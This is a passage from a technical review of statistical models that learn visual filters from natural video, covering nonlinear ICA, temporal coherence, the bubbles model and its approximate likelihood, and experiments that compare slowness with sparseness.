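log pₖ(sᵢ) = λᵢ(k) q(sᵢ) − log Zᵢ(k)

in segment k. The function q is the same in every segment, while the modulation λᵢ(k) varies and Zᵢ(k) makes the density integrate to 1. For Gaussian sources, q(s) = −s²/2 and λᵢ(k) is one divided by the variance.

The network has as many outputs, hᵢ(x), as there are sources, and a linear classifier uses them to identify the segment. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the classifier learns how the log density of x differs between each segment and the first. The nonlinear mixing distorts both densities in the same way, so its effect cancels out, leaving

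Σᵢ (λᵢ(k) − λᵢ(1)) q(sᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(k) hᵢ(x) + β(k)

where wᵢ(k) and β(k) do not depend on x. If the modulations of the sources vary independently enough across segments, one can solve these equations for the q(sᵢ). Each is a weighted sum of the network's outputs plus a constant, and linear ICA can then find the weights.

For Gaussian sources, this recovers their energies without their signs. Hyvärinen and Morioka also prove that if q depends strictly monotonically on |s|, the data determine the signs as well, up to one overall reversal for each source. Because the mixing is invertible, the points where a source is zero form a surface that divides the space of observations in two, and the source has one sign on each side. A monotonic rescaling of each source remains unknown. They warn that recovering the signs may be very difficult in practice.

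The proof does not cover two sources with identical modulation. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal in every segment, the sources enter the equations only through q(s₁) + q(s₂), which for Gaussian sources is −(s₁² + s₂²)/2. Distinguishing the segments can then reveal the combined energy of the two sources, but not the energy of each one.

In simulations with 20 sources and segments of 512 points, the method recovered the q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the competing methods failed. The results improved with more segments and worsened with stronger nonlinearity. Hyvärinen and Morioka also tried the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine volunteers. They trained the network on recordings made at rest and used its outputs to distinguish periods of auditory, visual, tactile and no stimulation. The method was consistently more accurate than the others, although this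 accuracy does not show that the network's outputs were true sources. They mention video as a promising application but did not test it.

### Learning filters from persistence

For video, the linear methods suggest a direct experiment. Hurri and Hyvärinen (2003), in *Simple-Cell-like Receptive Fields Maximize Temporal Coherence in Natural Video*, looked for filters whose outputs stay strong over time instead of filters with sparse outputs. The quantity that they maximised is the temporal response strength correlation,

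f = Σᵢ E{g(sᵢ(t)) g(sᵢ(t−τ))}

where g is a smooth, strictly convex function that has the same value for s and −s. With g(s) = s², and with every output at unit variance, f is the sum of the energy covariances plus the number of filters. Hurri and Hyvärinen used g(s) = log cosh s for their main result because it gives extreme values less influence. They required the outputs to be uncorrelated, since otherwise all the filters could converge on the same solution.

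In *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, Hurri and Hyvärinen took 200,000 samples of 16 × 16 pixels from natural video, with a lag of 40 milliseconds. They removed linear correlations over time, subtracted the local mean and normalised the samples. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the data from 256 to 160 dimensions, which kept 95 per cent of the signal's energy. The filters started from random values.

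The resulting basis vectors are oriented, cover small parts of the patch and come in several sizes, like the receptive fields of simple cells. In a quantitative comparison, they were similar to those from sparse coding. According to Hurri and Hyvärinen, this was the first time that temporal coherence had produced localised, oriented receptive fields at different scales from natural data. Researchers had previously associated temporal coherence mainly with complex cells.

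Removing the linear correlations over time makes this result more informative, because filters could otherwise have scored highly just by having signed outputs that changed slowly. Maximising f is also unlikely to have simply selected for sparseness. Shuffling the frames would turn each term of f into the square of the average of g(s). With g(s) = s², this is 1 for every filter, so f would not favour any of them. With log cosh, it is larger for less sparse outputs, so maximising f would work against sparseness. The order of the frames must therefore have contributed to the filters.

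But the two criteria are related. Suppose that each component has its own slowly changing variance signal and a z with no linear autocorrelation. Mixing two such components multiplies their kurtoses by a⁴ and b⁴, just as it does their energy covariances, so both criteria recover the original components. If lasting changes in variance cause both the sparseness and the temporal coherence, the two criteria should produce similar filters. The similarity of the filters supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, since natural video could be sparse and temporally coherent for separate reasons.

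### Predicting magnitudes across components

The first experiment considers each filter separately, so it does not reveal which filters belong together. For that, one can compare the energy of one component with the past energy of another:

cov(sᵢ(t)², sⱼ(t−τ)²).

In the block example, if two components share the variance signal, this covariance is 8.1 at a lag of one step, the same as between each component's energy and its own past energy. At zero lag, an energy covaries more strongly with itself than with the other energy because it includes its own random z², but z is drawn anew at each step. Only the variance signal connects energies one step apart, so the two components' past energies are equally useful for predicting either one's present energy.

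Hurri and Hyvärinen built their two-layer model on such relationships, using magnitudes instead of energies. Write |s(t)| for the list of the magnitudes of all the components at time t. The first layer predicts them from the previous ones:

|s(t)| = M |s(t−τ)| + ε(t).

The entry M(i, j) determines how much the past magnitude of component j contributes to the present magnitude of component i, and ε(t) is a random disturbance. (Hurri and Hyvärinen call it v(t), but it is not a variance signal.) The model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a variable as a weighted sum of past values.

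A magnitude can't be negative, so the disturbance must never be more negative than the prediction is positive. The model ensures this by setting, for each component separately,

ε(t) = max(−M |s(t−τ)|, u(t))

where the entries of u(t) are independent of one another. If u(t) would push a magnitude below zero, the magnitude becomes exactly zero.

The model next gives each component a random sign, plus or minus with equal probability. This makes the components linearly uncorrelated however strongly their magnitudes depend on each other, although a smoothly moving edge need not change sign at random. The second layer combines the signed components, each with unit variance, into the image patch x(t) = A s(t), where the columns of A are the basis vectors.

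Fitting the model means finding both M and the filters. Hurri and Hyvärinen alternate between the two, starting from random filters. With the filters fixed, they estimate M as

M ≈ C(τ) C(0)⁻¹

where C(τ) contains the covariances between the magnitudes at time t and those at time t−τ, and C(0) contains the covariances between magnitudes at the same time. The derivation has an additional constant factor, which they drop because it does not affect the best choice of filters. Without the restriction to non-negative magnitudes, this M would be the best linear predictor in the sense of least squares.

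Suppose that two components share the variance signal of the block example, and a third has an independent signal of the same kind. All four entries of M within the pair are then about 0.34. The third component has a weight of about 0.55 on its own past and zero on the past of the other two. M therefore shows which components form a group, even though their signed values are uncorrelated at every lag.

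With M fixed, the algorithm changes the filters to increase

f = Σᵢ Σⱼ M(i, j) cov(|sᵢ(t)|, |sⱼ(t−τ)|)

while keeping the outputs uncorrelated and at unit variance. If M had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this would again measure the persistence of each component separately. The other entries also give weight to pairs in which the past magnitude of one component predicts the present magnitude of the other.

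Hurri and Hyvärinen chose this objective heuristically rather than deriving it from a general principle such as maximum likelihood. They considered a rigorous derivation very difficult because the variables are not Gaussian and depend on each other in complicated ways. They report extensive simulations in which the algorithm successfully estimated a known model, which is useful evidence because the algorithm's two steps can reinforce each other. A large entry in M favors filters whose magnitudes are related, and these filters can in turn lead to a larger entry, so an accidental grouping in the random starting filters might grow.

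The researchers then applied it to the same video data as before. The basis vectors were again oriented, localised and of several sizes. To see how M grouped them, they used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map. They first shifted the entries of M so that none was negative and set its diagonal entries to 1. Basis vectors that were close together on the map mostly had similar orientations and positions. The map as a whole also had some order, with horizontal features on the left and vertical ones on the right.

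One would expect simple cells that feed the same complex cell to have similar orientations and positions. In the energy model, the pooled filters must also differ in phase, so proximity on the map alone does not establish that a group is insensitive to phase. The map is also a simplification, because M has 25,600 entries for the 160 components, far more information than 160 positions on a plane can preserve, and the researchers enlarged the tightest clusters to make them visible.

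Even so, the grouping depended more on the data than it does in topographic ICA. Hurri and Hyvärinen did not choose a grid or a neighbourhood size before fitting the model, and they used the flat map only to display the result. M can also represent relationships that have a direction. When an edge moves from one filter's area to another's, activity in the first filter predicts later activity in the second, but not the other way round. M(i, j) and M(j, i) can therefore differ, whereas a distance on a map is the same in both directions.

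Because the heuristic objective f is not a likelihood, it is harder to judge how well the model describes natural video. We can't use the value of f to tell whether the two-layer model gives real image sequences a higher probability than ICA or topographic ICA does.

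## The bubbles model and its estimation

Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen specified how hidden events generate every component in a stretch of video, then derived an approximate likelihood for the filters from that model rather than starting from a heuristic objective. In exchange, they gave up learning the pooling, which Hurri and Hyvärinen had learned in the two-layer model. The modeller chooses in advance which energies to pool and estimates only the filters from the data.

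### Temporal bubbles

The simplest version describes one component on its own. It begins with a hidden signal u(t), which is never negative and takes an independent value at every time step. Most of these values are at or near zero, and the rare large ones are the events that set off bursts of activity. A smoothing kernel φ spreads each event over nearby time steps. A pointwise function f turns the smoothed signal into the variance signal v(t), which then multiplies Gaussian white noise z(t) with mean 0 and variance 1:

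v(t) = f(Σ_τ φ(τ) u(t − τ)), s(t) = v(t) z(t).

The modeller chooses both φ and f beforehand. (In topographic ICA, φ stood for the pointwise function. From here on, φ is the kernel over time and f is the pointwise function.)

Suppose that u is 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, that φ equals 1 over ten successive time steps, and that f is the square root, so that v² is simply the smoothed signal. A single event then raises v² from 0 to 10 for ten steps. The component is silent about 90 per cent of the time, and during a burst its values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Because v² is a weighted sum of independent values, the energy covariance depends on how far the kernel overlaps with a shifted copy of itself:

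cov(s(t)², s(t−τ)²) = Var(u) Σₖ φ(k) φ(k + τ), for τ ≠ 0.

In the example, Var(u) is 0.99 and the overlap at a lag of τ steps is 10 − τ. The covariance is therefore 8.91 at a lag of one step and reaches zero at ten. These values are close to those of the earlier block example, but bursts can now begin at any moment and overlap one another.

The variance of v² in the example is 9.9, so the kurtosis is 3 × 9.9 = 29.7. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen's paper mistakenly gives the kurtosis here as three times the variance of v instead of v². The difference can be large. If v² is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, the variance of v is 0.9, so the misprinted formula gives a kurtosis of 2.7 instead of 27. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the correct formula in their derivation of topographic ICA.

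The model requires z to be Gaussian, so it excludes the earlier example of a component that was temporally coherent but not sparse, in which z was +1 or −1.

### Spatiotemporal bubbles

The full model arranges the components on a grid, as topographic ICA does, and gives each grid position j its own hidden signal uⱼ(t). An event now spreads both over time, through φ, and across the grid, through the neighbourhood function h(i, j):

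vᵢ(t) = f(Σⱼ h(i, j) Σ_τ φ(τ) uⱼ(t − τ)), sᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t) zᵢ(t).

All the u's and z's are independent of one another. The last step is the usual linear mixing into the image patch, x(t) = A s(t), with the same basis vectors in every frame.

If f is again the square root, the covariance between the energy of one component and the past energy of another is Var(u) multiplied by their overlap on the grid and their overlap in time. With 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, two side-by-side components share six of their nine hidden signals, so their overlap on the grid is two thirds of its maximum. With the ten-step kernel, the overlap in time at a lag of five steps is half its maximum. The covariance between the energies of side-by-side components at this lag is therefore a third of the variance of v².

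For other monotonic functions f, this formula doesn't hold exactly, but the covariance still can't be negative. A general theorem guarantees that two quantities have a covariance of at least zero if both increase, or both decrease, with each of a set of independent variables. This nearly proves the topographic ICA paper's conjecture that neighbouring energies stay positively correlated after the pointwise function is applied.

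Hyvärinen illustrates how sparseness, topography and temporal coherence combine, using 20 filters along a line over 20 time steps. In a plain sparse representation, the active points are scattered. Topography makes neighbouring filters active at the same instant, and temporal coherence keeps a single filter active for several steps. With both, activity forms compact patches, called bubbles, in the plane of filter position and time.

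### What a bubble represents in video

According to Hyvärinen, a bubble in video corresponds to a short contour, possibly moving, with a given orientation and frequency inside a small window of space and time. He adds that a bubble differs slightly from the spatial receptive field of a complex cell because it also has a time course.

One could also model such an event by applying ICA to short clips, treating ten frames of a patch as one long vector. Each basis vector would then be a short film, such as a bar drifting to the right. Its coefficient could strengthen or weaken the film or swap light and dark, but that one number would determine the whole event.

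A bubble sets only the variances of the components, and the model draws a new sign and amplitude for every component at every time step. A bubble that covers nine components for ten frames therefore leaves 90 signed values undetermined. The same bubble can account for a bar that drifts right, a bar that drifts left or an edge that stays still, if the basis vectors in the neighbourhood can represent all three.

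The drawback is that the model does not favour smooth movement. As stripes drift past a filter, its output alternates regularly between positive and negative. But given the variance signals, the model assigns exactly the same probability to a sequence with those magnitudes and random signs.

Large movements cause a different difficulty. The neighbourhood in space and time is the product h(i, j) φ(τ), so a bubble keeps the same shape and position on the grid while its strength changes. An edge that shifts slightly can stay within the pool, but an edge that crosses the patch activates one neighbourhood after another. The model has to treat these activations as separate events, although the first makes the next more likely. The matrix M of the two-layer model can represent this succession.

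### Deriving an approximate likelihood

Fitting the filters by maximum likelihood requires the probability of the components, which is found by integrating over the hidden signals uⱼ(t) at every grid position and time step. For 160 components and 100 frames, that is 16,000 variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues already needed an approximation for still images, where each patch has a separate integral, because random sampling would have required a lot of computation. In the bubbles model, the integrals for successive frames are also linked, because each event affects several frames.

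The derivation makes the problem manageable through a special choice of f. Write

qᵢ(t) = Σⱼ h(i, j) Σ_τ φ(τ) uⱼ(t − τ)

for the smoothed hidden signal, and let f(q) = q^(−1/2). The variance of sᵢ(t) is then 1/qᵢ(t), and for given hidden signals the density of all the components is

p(s | u) = Πᵢ Πₜ √(qᵢ(t)/(2π)) exp(−½ qᵢ(t) sᵢ(t)²).

The exponents add up to −½ times a sum in which every uⱼ(t) appears only to the first power. One can therefore rearrange the sum so that it runs over the hidden signals:

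Σᵢ Σₜ qᵢ(t) sᵢ(t)² = Σⱼ Σₜ uⱼ(t) bⱼ(t)

where

bⱼ(t) = Σᵢ h(i, j) Σ_τ φ(τ) sᵢ(t + τ)².

bⱼ(t) is a pooled energy, a weighted sum of the energies of neighbouring components in nearby frames. It contains t + τ instead of t − τ because it collects the energies that uⱼ(t) could have influenced. If the kernel is symmetric in time, both signs give the same sum.

The square roots in front of the exponentials still mix the hidden signals. But every term of qᵢ(t) is non-negative, so dropping all the terms except the component's own can only make it smaller:

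√qᵢ(t) ≥ √(h(i, i) φ(0) uᵢ(t)).

With the smaller value in its place, the whole expression becomes a product of factors that each contain a single uⱼ(t). The integral over 16,000 variables turns into 16,000 separate integrals over one variable. If W is the matrix of filters and T the number of frames, the result is

log L ≈ T log |det W| + Σₜ Σⱼ G(bⱼ(t))

with

G(b) = log ∫ √(h(i, i) φ(0) u/(2π)) exp(−½ u b) p(u) du.

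Here p(u) is the density of the hidden signals, and h(i, i) is the same for every component. In the short paper that introduced bubbles, Hyvärinen simply defined a likelihood of this form by analogy with topographic ICA. The longer derivation shows which generative model the likelihood comes from and where the approximation is made.

With this choice of f, the variance is 1/q, so a large u now suppresses the components around it instead of activating them. A bubble appears where all the hidden signals within reach are small at once. The energies of neighbouring components remain positively correlated because their variances fall together when a hidden signal they share rises.

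To find a plausible distribution of u for still images, Hyvärinen and colleagues raised an exponentially distributed variable to a power. A power of −1.8 and a rate of 0.09 reproduced the distribution of a typical image component very well. Half the values of this u are below about 0.025, but roughly one in eleven is greater than 1. They presumably used the inverse square root here too, because the square root would have given the components an infinite variance.

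### Checking the approximation

One can evaluate the integral for G exactly if each u is the square of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is exp(−u/2)/√(2πu), so the factor √u cancels and leaves

G(b) = −log(1 + b) + ½ log(h(i, i) φ(0)/π²).

(The topographic ICA paper multiplies by π² in the constant instead of dividing, which makes no difference to the filters.)

Without smoothing in time or pooling across components, q consists of a single term, so the lower bound is exact. If that term has a weight of 1, the density of a component is

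p(s) = 1/(π(1 + s²)),

which is the Cauchy density. This is the right answer, because s is then one Gaussian variable divided by the absolute value of another, and that ratio has a Cauchy distribution.

A Cauchy variable has infinite variance, so the formula for kurtosis does not apply to it. Pooling makes the tails lighter. If q is the sum of nine squared Gaussians, each component follows a scaled Student's t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, whose kurtosis at unit variance is 1.2.

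A group of two components shows how pooling affects the bound. Let both components have q = u₁ + u₂ at a single moment, and write r² for s₁² + s₂². The exact density is 1/(π(1 + r²)²), while the approximation gives 1/(π²(1 + r²)²). The approximation is too low by a constant factor of π, so maximizing it gives the same filters as maximizing the true likelihood. With squared Gaussian u's, this agreement holds for separate groups of any size.

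The factor is no longer constant when pools overlap, as they do on a grid or in a sliding window of time. The approximation then understates the probability of the data most at the edges of bubbles, where active pools border quiet ones. A quiet component just outside a bubble probably has a small u of its own, because the active components beside it depend on the same u, while the u's on its other side can be large. The bound for that component keeps the small term and drops the large ones.

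The approximate density also does not integrate to 1. In the example of two components, it integrates to 1/π, or about 0.32. This is harmless while h and φ stay fixed, but a higher log L for one kernel than for another does not show that the first kernel describes the video better. The modeller therefore can't use log L to choose how long bubbles should last or how many components they should cover.

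*Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules* (2021) approaches the integral differently. It builds a topographic prior with Student's t-distributions from independent Gaussian variables, extends the prior's neighbourhoods over time, and replaces the linear mixing with a flexible function. It maximises the evidence lower bound, which is also a lower bound on the likelihood, but training can tighten this bound by improving an approximation to the distribution of the hidden variables given the data.

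### The choice of G

The algorithm for the bubbles model uses

G(b) = −√(b + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant. Apart from ε and the scale of b, this function also corresponds to a definite distribution of u. If u is 1/t, where t has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the integral gives −√(2b) plus a constant when the weights are 1. A component without pooling then has the Laplacian density that is common in ICA.

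G is convex whatever the distribution of u, because the logarithm of a weighted average of exponentials is always convex in the exponent. Hyvärinen and colleagues conjecture that, as in ordinary ICA, the exact form of G matters little as long as its overall shape is right. Their simulations supported this. With photographs, the logarithmic and square-root functions gave essentially identical results, but G(b) = b² gave unsatisfactory ones, as they had expected because of its relation to kurtosis.

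The quadratic function is still useful for seeing what the objective favours. Squaring the pooled energy and taking the average gives

E{bⱼ(t)²} = Σ h(i, j) h(k, j) φ(τ) φ(τ′) E{sᵢ(t + τ)² sₖ(t + τ′)²}

where the sum runs over all pairs of components i and k and all pairs of shifts τ and τ′. If the pool contains nine components over five frames with equal weights, it has 45 energies and the sum has 2,025 terms:

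- 45 terms are the average fourth power of a single output, which measures sparseness.
- 180 terms multiply a component's energy by its own energy in another frame, which measures temporal coherence.
- 360 terms multiply the energies of two components in the same frame, as in topographic ICA.
- 1,440 terms multiply the energies of two different components in different frames.

The outputs have unit variance, so the average energies are fixed. Maximising the sum therefore means increasing the kurtoses and the energy covariances, with weights that h and φ determine. The square-root function favours the same kinds of dependence but gives extreme values less influence, and it does not split into separate kurtosis and covariance terms.

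### Earlier models as special cases

The pools also show how the bubbles model contains its predecessors. If h(i, j) is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise, each component has its own pool. If φ(τ) is 1 for τ = 0 and 0 otherwise, each pool covers only one frame. Together, these two settings give bᵢ(t) = sᵢ(t)², and the likelihood becomes that of ordinary ICA, with G(s²) as the log density of a component. Other choices give the remaining models:

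| Components in a pool | Frames in a pool | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | ICA |
| A separate group | One | Independent subspace analysis |
| An overlapping neighbourhood | One | Topographic ICA |
| One | Several | Temporal bubbles |
| An overlapping neighbourhood | Several | Spatiotemporal bubbles |

Separate groups with pools of several frames would give a further model, in which whole subspaces stay active for a while.

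The table omits temporal coherence on its own. The criterion that Hurri and Hyvärinen maximised for single filters compares outputs at two different times and has no term for the sparseness of an output at one time. In the bubbles model, every pool includes its own frame because the lower bound requires φ(0) > 0. Temporal bubbles therefore always combine temporal coherence with sparseness. To tell how much each contributed to a good result, one has to compare it with results from ICA and from temporal coherence alone.

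### The algorithm

Write y(t) for the whitened patch at time t and wᵢ for the filter that gives sᵢ(t) = wᵢᵀy(t). (The ICA likelihood used z and v for these, but both letters now have other meanings.) The filters are the rows of the matrix W. The algorithm starts with random orthogonal filters and proceeds as follows:

1. Whiten the frames, usually keeping only the principal components with the largest variance.
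2. Take a random sample of short sequences of consecutive frames, and compute the outputs sᵢ(t) and the pooled energies bⱼ(t).
3. Move every filter a small step in the direction that increases the approximate likelihood.
4. Make the filters orthogonal and of unit length again, then return to step 2 until they stop changing.

The samples have to be sequences because a pool extends over several frames. If one drew single frames at random, the energies in a pool would come from unrelated scenes.

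For step 3, the chain rule gives

Δwᵢ ∝ E{y(t) sᵢ(t) rᵢ(t)}

with

rᵢ(t) = Σⱼ h(i, j) Σ_τ φ(τ) g(bⱼ(t − τ))

where g is the derivative of G. The factor rᵢ(t) combines information from all the pools to which sᵢ(t) contributes. With a pool of one component and one frame, this is the ordinary ICA rule, and with a one-frame kernel it is the rule for topographic ICA.

For the square-root function, g(b) = −1/(2√(b + ε)). This is always negative, so each update pushes the outputs towards zero, much more strongly when the pooled energy is low. Ignoring ε, g is about −0.17 for a pooled energy of 9 and −5 for a pooled energy of 0.01. Step 4 then restores the unit variance that step 3 reduced. Over many repetitions, the filters change so that more of their energy occurs when the rest of the pool is active.

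The constant ε keeps g bounded when a pool is nearly inactive and b approaches zero. For topographic ICA, Hyvärinen and colleagues set ε to 0.001 for photographs and 0.005 for simulations.

Step 4 replaces W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W. Multiplying the new matrix by its transpose gives the identity matrix, so the outputs are again uncorrelated with unit variance. As in ICA, this also makes the first term of the log likelihood zero.

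Hyvärinen and colleagues interpret the corresponding rule for topographic ICA as a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to the product of its input and its output. They take rᵢ to be feedback from complex cells that modulates this change. In the bubbles model, this feedback would arrive late because rᵢ(t) depends on frames after t. This is true even if an event can influence only the present and future frames, since the pools that contain sᵢ(t) also contain later energies.

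With the square-root function, the overall scale of h and φ barely affects the best filters. Doubling every weight multiplies the objective by √2, apart from the effect of ε, so the modeller only needs to choose the shapes of h and φ. The logarithmic function lacks this property, but Hyvärinen and colleagues ignored the scale in their experiments without apparent harm.

The bubbles model learns the same number of parameters as ICA. For 160 whitened dimensions, W is a rotation with 12,720 free angles, regardless of pool size.

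## Tests of the bubbles model on natural video

ICA and the bubbles model both estimate a rotation of the whitened data. In their 2003 paper, Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen compared the accuracy of the two estimates on signals for which they knew the correct rotation. They then fitted the full bubbles model to natural video twice, once with filters that act on single frames and once with filters that extend over several frames.

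### Separating mixed filter outputs

In each of 268 trials, the researchers mixed the outputs of four linear filters on natural video and tried to recover the original outputs. The task is small because a rotation of four signals has only six free angles, but signals from real video might not satisfy the model's assumptions.

Pooling the energy of each output over time reduced the error by a factor of about 2.8 compared with sparseness alone, which uses one frame at a time. Pooling over more than five to seven samples (200 to 300 milliseconds) brought little further improvement.

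The model may explain why the gain levels off. A single energy, s² = v²z², is a poor estimate of v², because z² has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. If v stays the same for n frames, the average of the n energies has a relative error of √(2/n), which is 141 per cent for one frame, 63 per cent for five and 53 per cent for seven, so each extra frame helps less than the one before. Real bursts also end, and pooling past the end of a burst adds unrelated energies.

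Temporal coherence alone produced errors about three times as large as those from sparseness alone. It was therefore more useful when combined with sparseness than when used in its place.

If each signal had its own slowly changing variance, independent of the others, all three objectives should recover the originals from unlimited data. The trials therefore measure how accurately each objective recovers them when the sample is limited and the data depart from the model. They can't show that the four filters describe video well, because the error only measures how close each attempt came to those filters.

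### Maps from video

The second experiment used 70,000 patches and arranged the components on a 14 × 14 grid. The resulting map looked much like one from topographic ICA, so adding time to the pools made little visible difference to the filters. This is compatible with the separation trials, because pooling over time can make an estimate more precise without changing what the best filters look like, and precision is hard to judge from a map.

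The third experiment used space-time filters on a 17 × 17 grid, giving 289 components. A space-time filter weights the pixels of several successive frames, so its output can depend on the direction of motion. It can therefore capture some of the movement that a model with single-frame filters treats as part of the random signs and amplitudes of the components. The pool still describes how long the activity lasts.

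Neither map shows that the bubbles model describes video better than its predecessors do. Neighbouring filters are similar partly because of the neighbourhoods that Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen chose. They did not compare likelihoods, which would have been difficult with their approximation, and they concede that they have not shown that the model is superior.

Research on still images suggests that any gain in likelihood might be modest. Independent subspace analysis is a better statistical model of photographs than ICA, but it reduces redundancy (the information that outputs repeat) only very slightly more, according to the abstract of *What is the Goal of Complex Cell Coding in V1?*, which cites 2010 work by Sinz, Simoncelli and Bethge.

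### Slow subspaces

Hyvärinen, Hurri and Väyrynen also claimed that subspaces with sparse pooled energies coincide with subspaces whose pooled energies are stable over time. One can test this claim without their algorithm. If it is true, it would hardly matter which of the two properties one maximised.

An earlier experiment had pointed in the same direction. Kayser, Einhäuser and colleagues (2001), in *Extracting Slow Subspaces from Natural Videos Leads to Complex Cells*, used video from a camera mounted on a cat's head. They took 11,000 pairs of patches, each pair from the same place in two successive frames, 40 milliseconds apart. The patches measured 10 × 10 pixels, and the researchers kept 30 principal components. They then trained five units, each of which combined four filters into a pooled magnitude:

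A(t) = √(Σⱼ sⱼ(t)²).

The objective penalises changes in this magnitude relative to its variance:

E{(A(t) − A(t−1))²} / Var(A) = 2 − 2ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the magnitudes in successive frames. A unit therefore scores well if its pooled magnitude changes slowly, even if the filters inside it change sign from one frame to the next. Researchers call this method slow subspace analysis. Independent subspace analysis uses the same arrangement of filters and pools but maximises sparseness.

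After training, most filters resembled simple cells. The four filters in a unit had the same preferred orientation but differed in position, so the unit responded to a bar of that orientation anywhere within a small area. The units also responded equally to light and dark bars, but squaring the filter outputs guarantees this even without training.

To test whether the order of the frames mattered, Kayser and colleagues paired the patches at random, and the systematic structure disappeared. As they increased the time between the two patches in a pair, the units became less selective for orientation and more selective for position, until the two measures of selectivity were equal within the margin of error. These controls show that the grouping depended on the temporal order of the video, which a map alone does not show.

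The units looked comparable to those that Hyvärinen and Hoyer had obtained from photographs by maximising sparseness. Kayser and colleagues asked how far the two objectives were equivalent, but their experiment could not answer this question. Five units with four filters each use only 20 of the 30 available dimensions, so training could leave out patterns that change quickly. Increasing the number of principal components did not solve this problem, because there were still only five units and most of them ended up with similar preferences.

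### Complete sets of filters

Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) removed this freedom in *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* by learning complete sets of filters. They used patches of 11 × 11 pixels, subtracted the mean brightness and whitened all 120 remaining dimensions. Both methods had to divide these dimensions into 60 pairs of filters, and they differed only in whether the objective rewarded slow changes in the pooled energies or sparseness of those energies.

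The first test used artificial movement, created by sliding a window over photographs by up to two pixels at a time in each direction. Slow subspace analysis produced sine-wave filters that extended across the whole patch. The two filters in a pair had nearly the same orientation and frequency, and their phases differed by about a quarter of a cycle. The pooled energies were therefore close to the patch's power spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each orientation and frequency.

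The reason is easiest to see if the patch wraps around, so that whatever leaves on the left comes back on the right. Moving such a patch changes only the phase of each sine wave, so the energy C² + S² of a pair stays constant, as in the energy model of complex cells. When the method was run on artificial patches of this kind, starting from random filters, it recovered the Fourier basis, the standard set of such sine waves, to arbitrary precision.

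In an ordinary window, new pixels enter at the edge, so no filter pair can be perfectly stable. Lies and colleagues started another run from the Fourier basis and found that the best filters did not move far from it. For shifts of up to one pixel, optimisation reduced the average penalty for change on new data from 0.177 to 0.154, and for shifts of up to three pixels from 0.419 to 0.404. The optimised set lost some stability in the slowest 20 to 30 pairs but gained more in the fastest ones.

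The temporal objective also adapted the filters to other movements. Rotating the photographs produced filters with waves that run around the centre of the patch. Changing the photographs' scale produced filters with waves near the patch's borders, where enlarging or shrinking an image looks like a local shift outwards or inwards.

The slow filters for natural movies again resembled those for translation. The sparse filters from the same movies looked very different because each responded to a small part of the patch. Lies and colleagues concluded that slowness works against the localisation that sparseness encourages.

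They suggest that others missed this because previous studies had inspected only low-frequency filters, for which the two kinds of shape are hard to tell apart. In a patch 10 pixels wide, a wave with a period of 10 pixels completes one cycle, so it looks like the single light and dark band of a localised filter. A wave with a period of 2.5 pixels completes four cycles, which makes it easy to see whether the filter covers the whole patch or only part of it. Kayser's units were mostly low-frequency, since coarse patterns change least as an image moves.

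Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, reported a good match between slow functions and complex cells. However, their results included more filters with a narrow frequency range than real cells show, and waves with many cycles are expected to have a narrow range. They suggested that their use of principal component analysis might have caused this excess. Lies and colleagues argue that it instead reduced the excess, because discarding the weaker principal components removes high frequencies, where the filters with the narrowest range occur.

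### Combining slowness and sparseness

Lies and colleagues also maximised weighted mixtures of the slowness and sparseness objectives. For each mixture, they measured how much of the largest possible gain in each property the filters achieved. At an intermediate weight, the filters achieved slightly more than 80 per cent of both gains. A set of filters can therefore be fairly slow and fairly sparse at once, even though the best filters for each property look very different.

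Measuring slowness and sparseness with a different function of the same pooled energies could change the percentages, so the 80 per cent figure does not mean that the two properties share four fifths of their structure.

The filter shapes are more informative. At this intermediate weight, they looked quite similar to those from sparseness alone, which may explain why no conflict had appeared in earlier models that combined the objectives. Lies and colleagues conclude that the filters in those models would have changed little without slowness but drastically without sparseness.

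In *Unsupervised Learning of Spatiotemporally Coherent Metrics* (2014), Goroshin, Bruna and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They trained a small neural network on about 170,000 patches of 20 × 20 pixels from films. The network had 512 basis vectors in groups of four, and training penalized changes in each group's pooled magnitude between frames. They also required the network to reconstruct the patches, so that it could not minimize the penalty by giving constant outputs. Lies and colleagues had prevented this by keeping the filters orthogonal.

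Without a penalty on activity, the basis vectors closely resembled sine waves spanning the whole patch, and most groups contained vectors of one frequency with different phases. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity made the basis more localised. Goroshin and colleagues show only the slowest 32 of the 128 groups from the run without this penalty, so the evidence is incomplete. The agreement still makes it less likely that the wide filters were peculiar to one algorithm or set of films.

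An earlier result is harder to reconcile with theirs. In *How Are Complex Cell Properties Adapted to the Statistics of Natural Stimuli?* (2003), Körding, Kayser and colleagues maximised the stability of 100 units, each with two filters, and obtained localised, nearly round receptive fields. They had multiplied each 30 × 30 pixel patch by a bell-shaped window, which could have produced that shape, but they report that without the window the receptive fields were still localised and did not fill the patch.

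Two things may explain the difference. Körding and colleagues kept only principal components 2 to 100 of the 900 dimensions, which again excludes fine patterns. They also penalised correlations between the activities of units. A single edge contains many frequencies and would activate several patch-wide units at once, so the penalty may have pushed the units towards different places. Slow subspace analysis, as Lies and colleagues used it, keeps the filters orthogonal but allows the pooled energies of different pairs to be correlated.

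### Comparisons with complex cells

Körding and colleagues found that training for slowness and training for sparseness produced different units, although the slow units' filters were localised. They measured each unit's sensitivity to phase by taking the difference between its largest and smallest responses to a drifting grating and dividing by its average response. The slow units averaged 0.41, close to the 0.40 of real complex cells. Units they trained for sparseness on the same video, using Hyvärinen and Hoyer's program, averaged 0.65.

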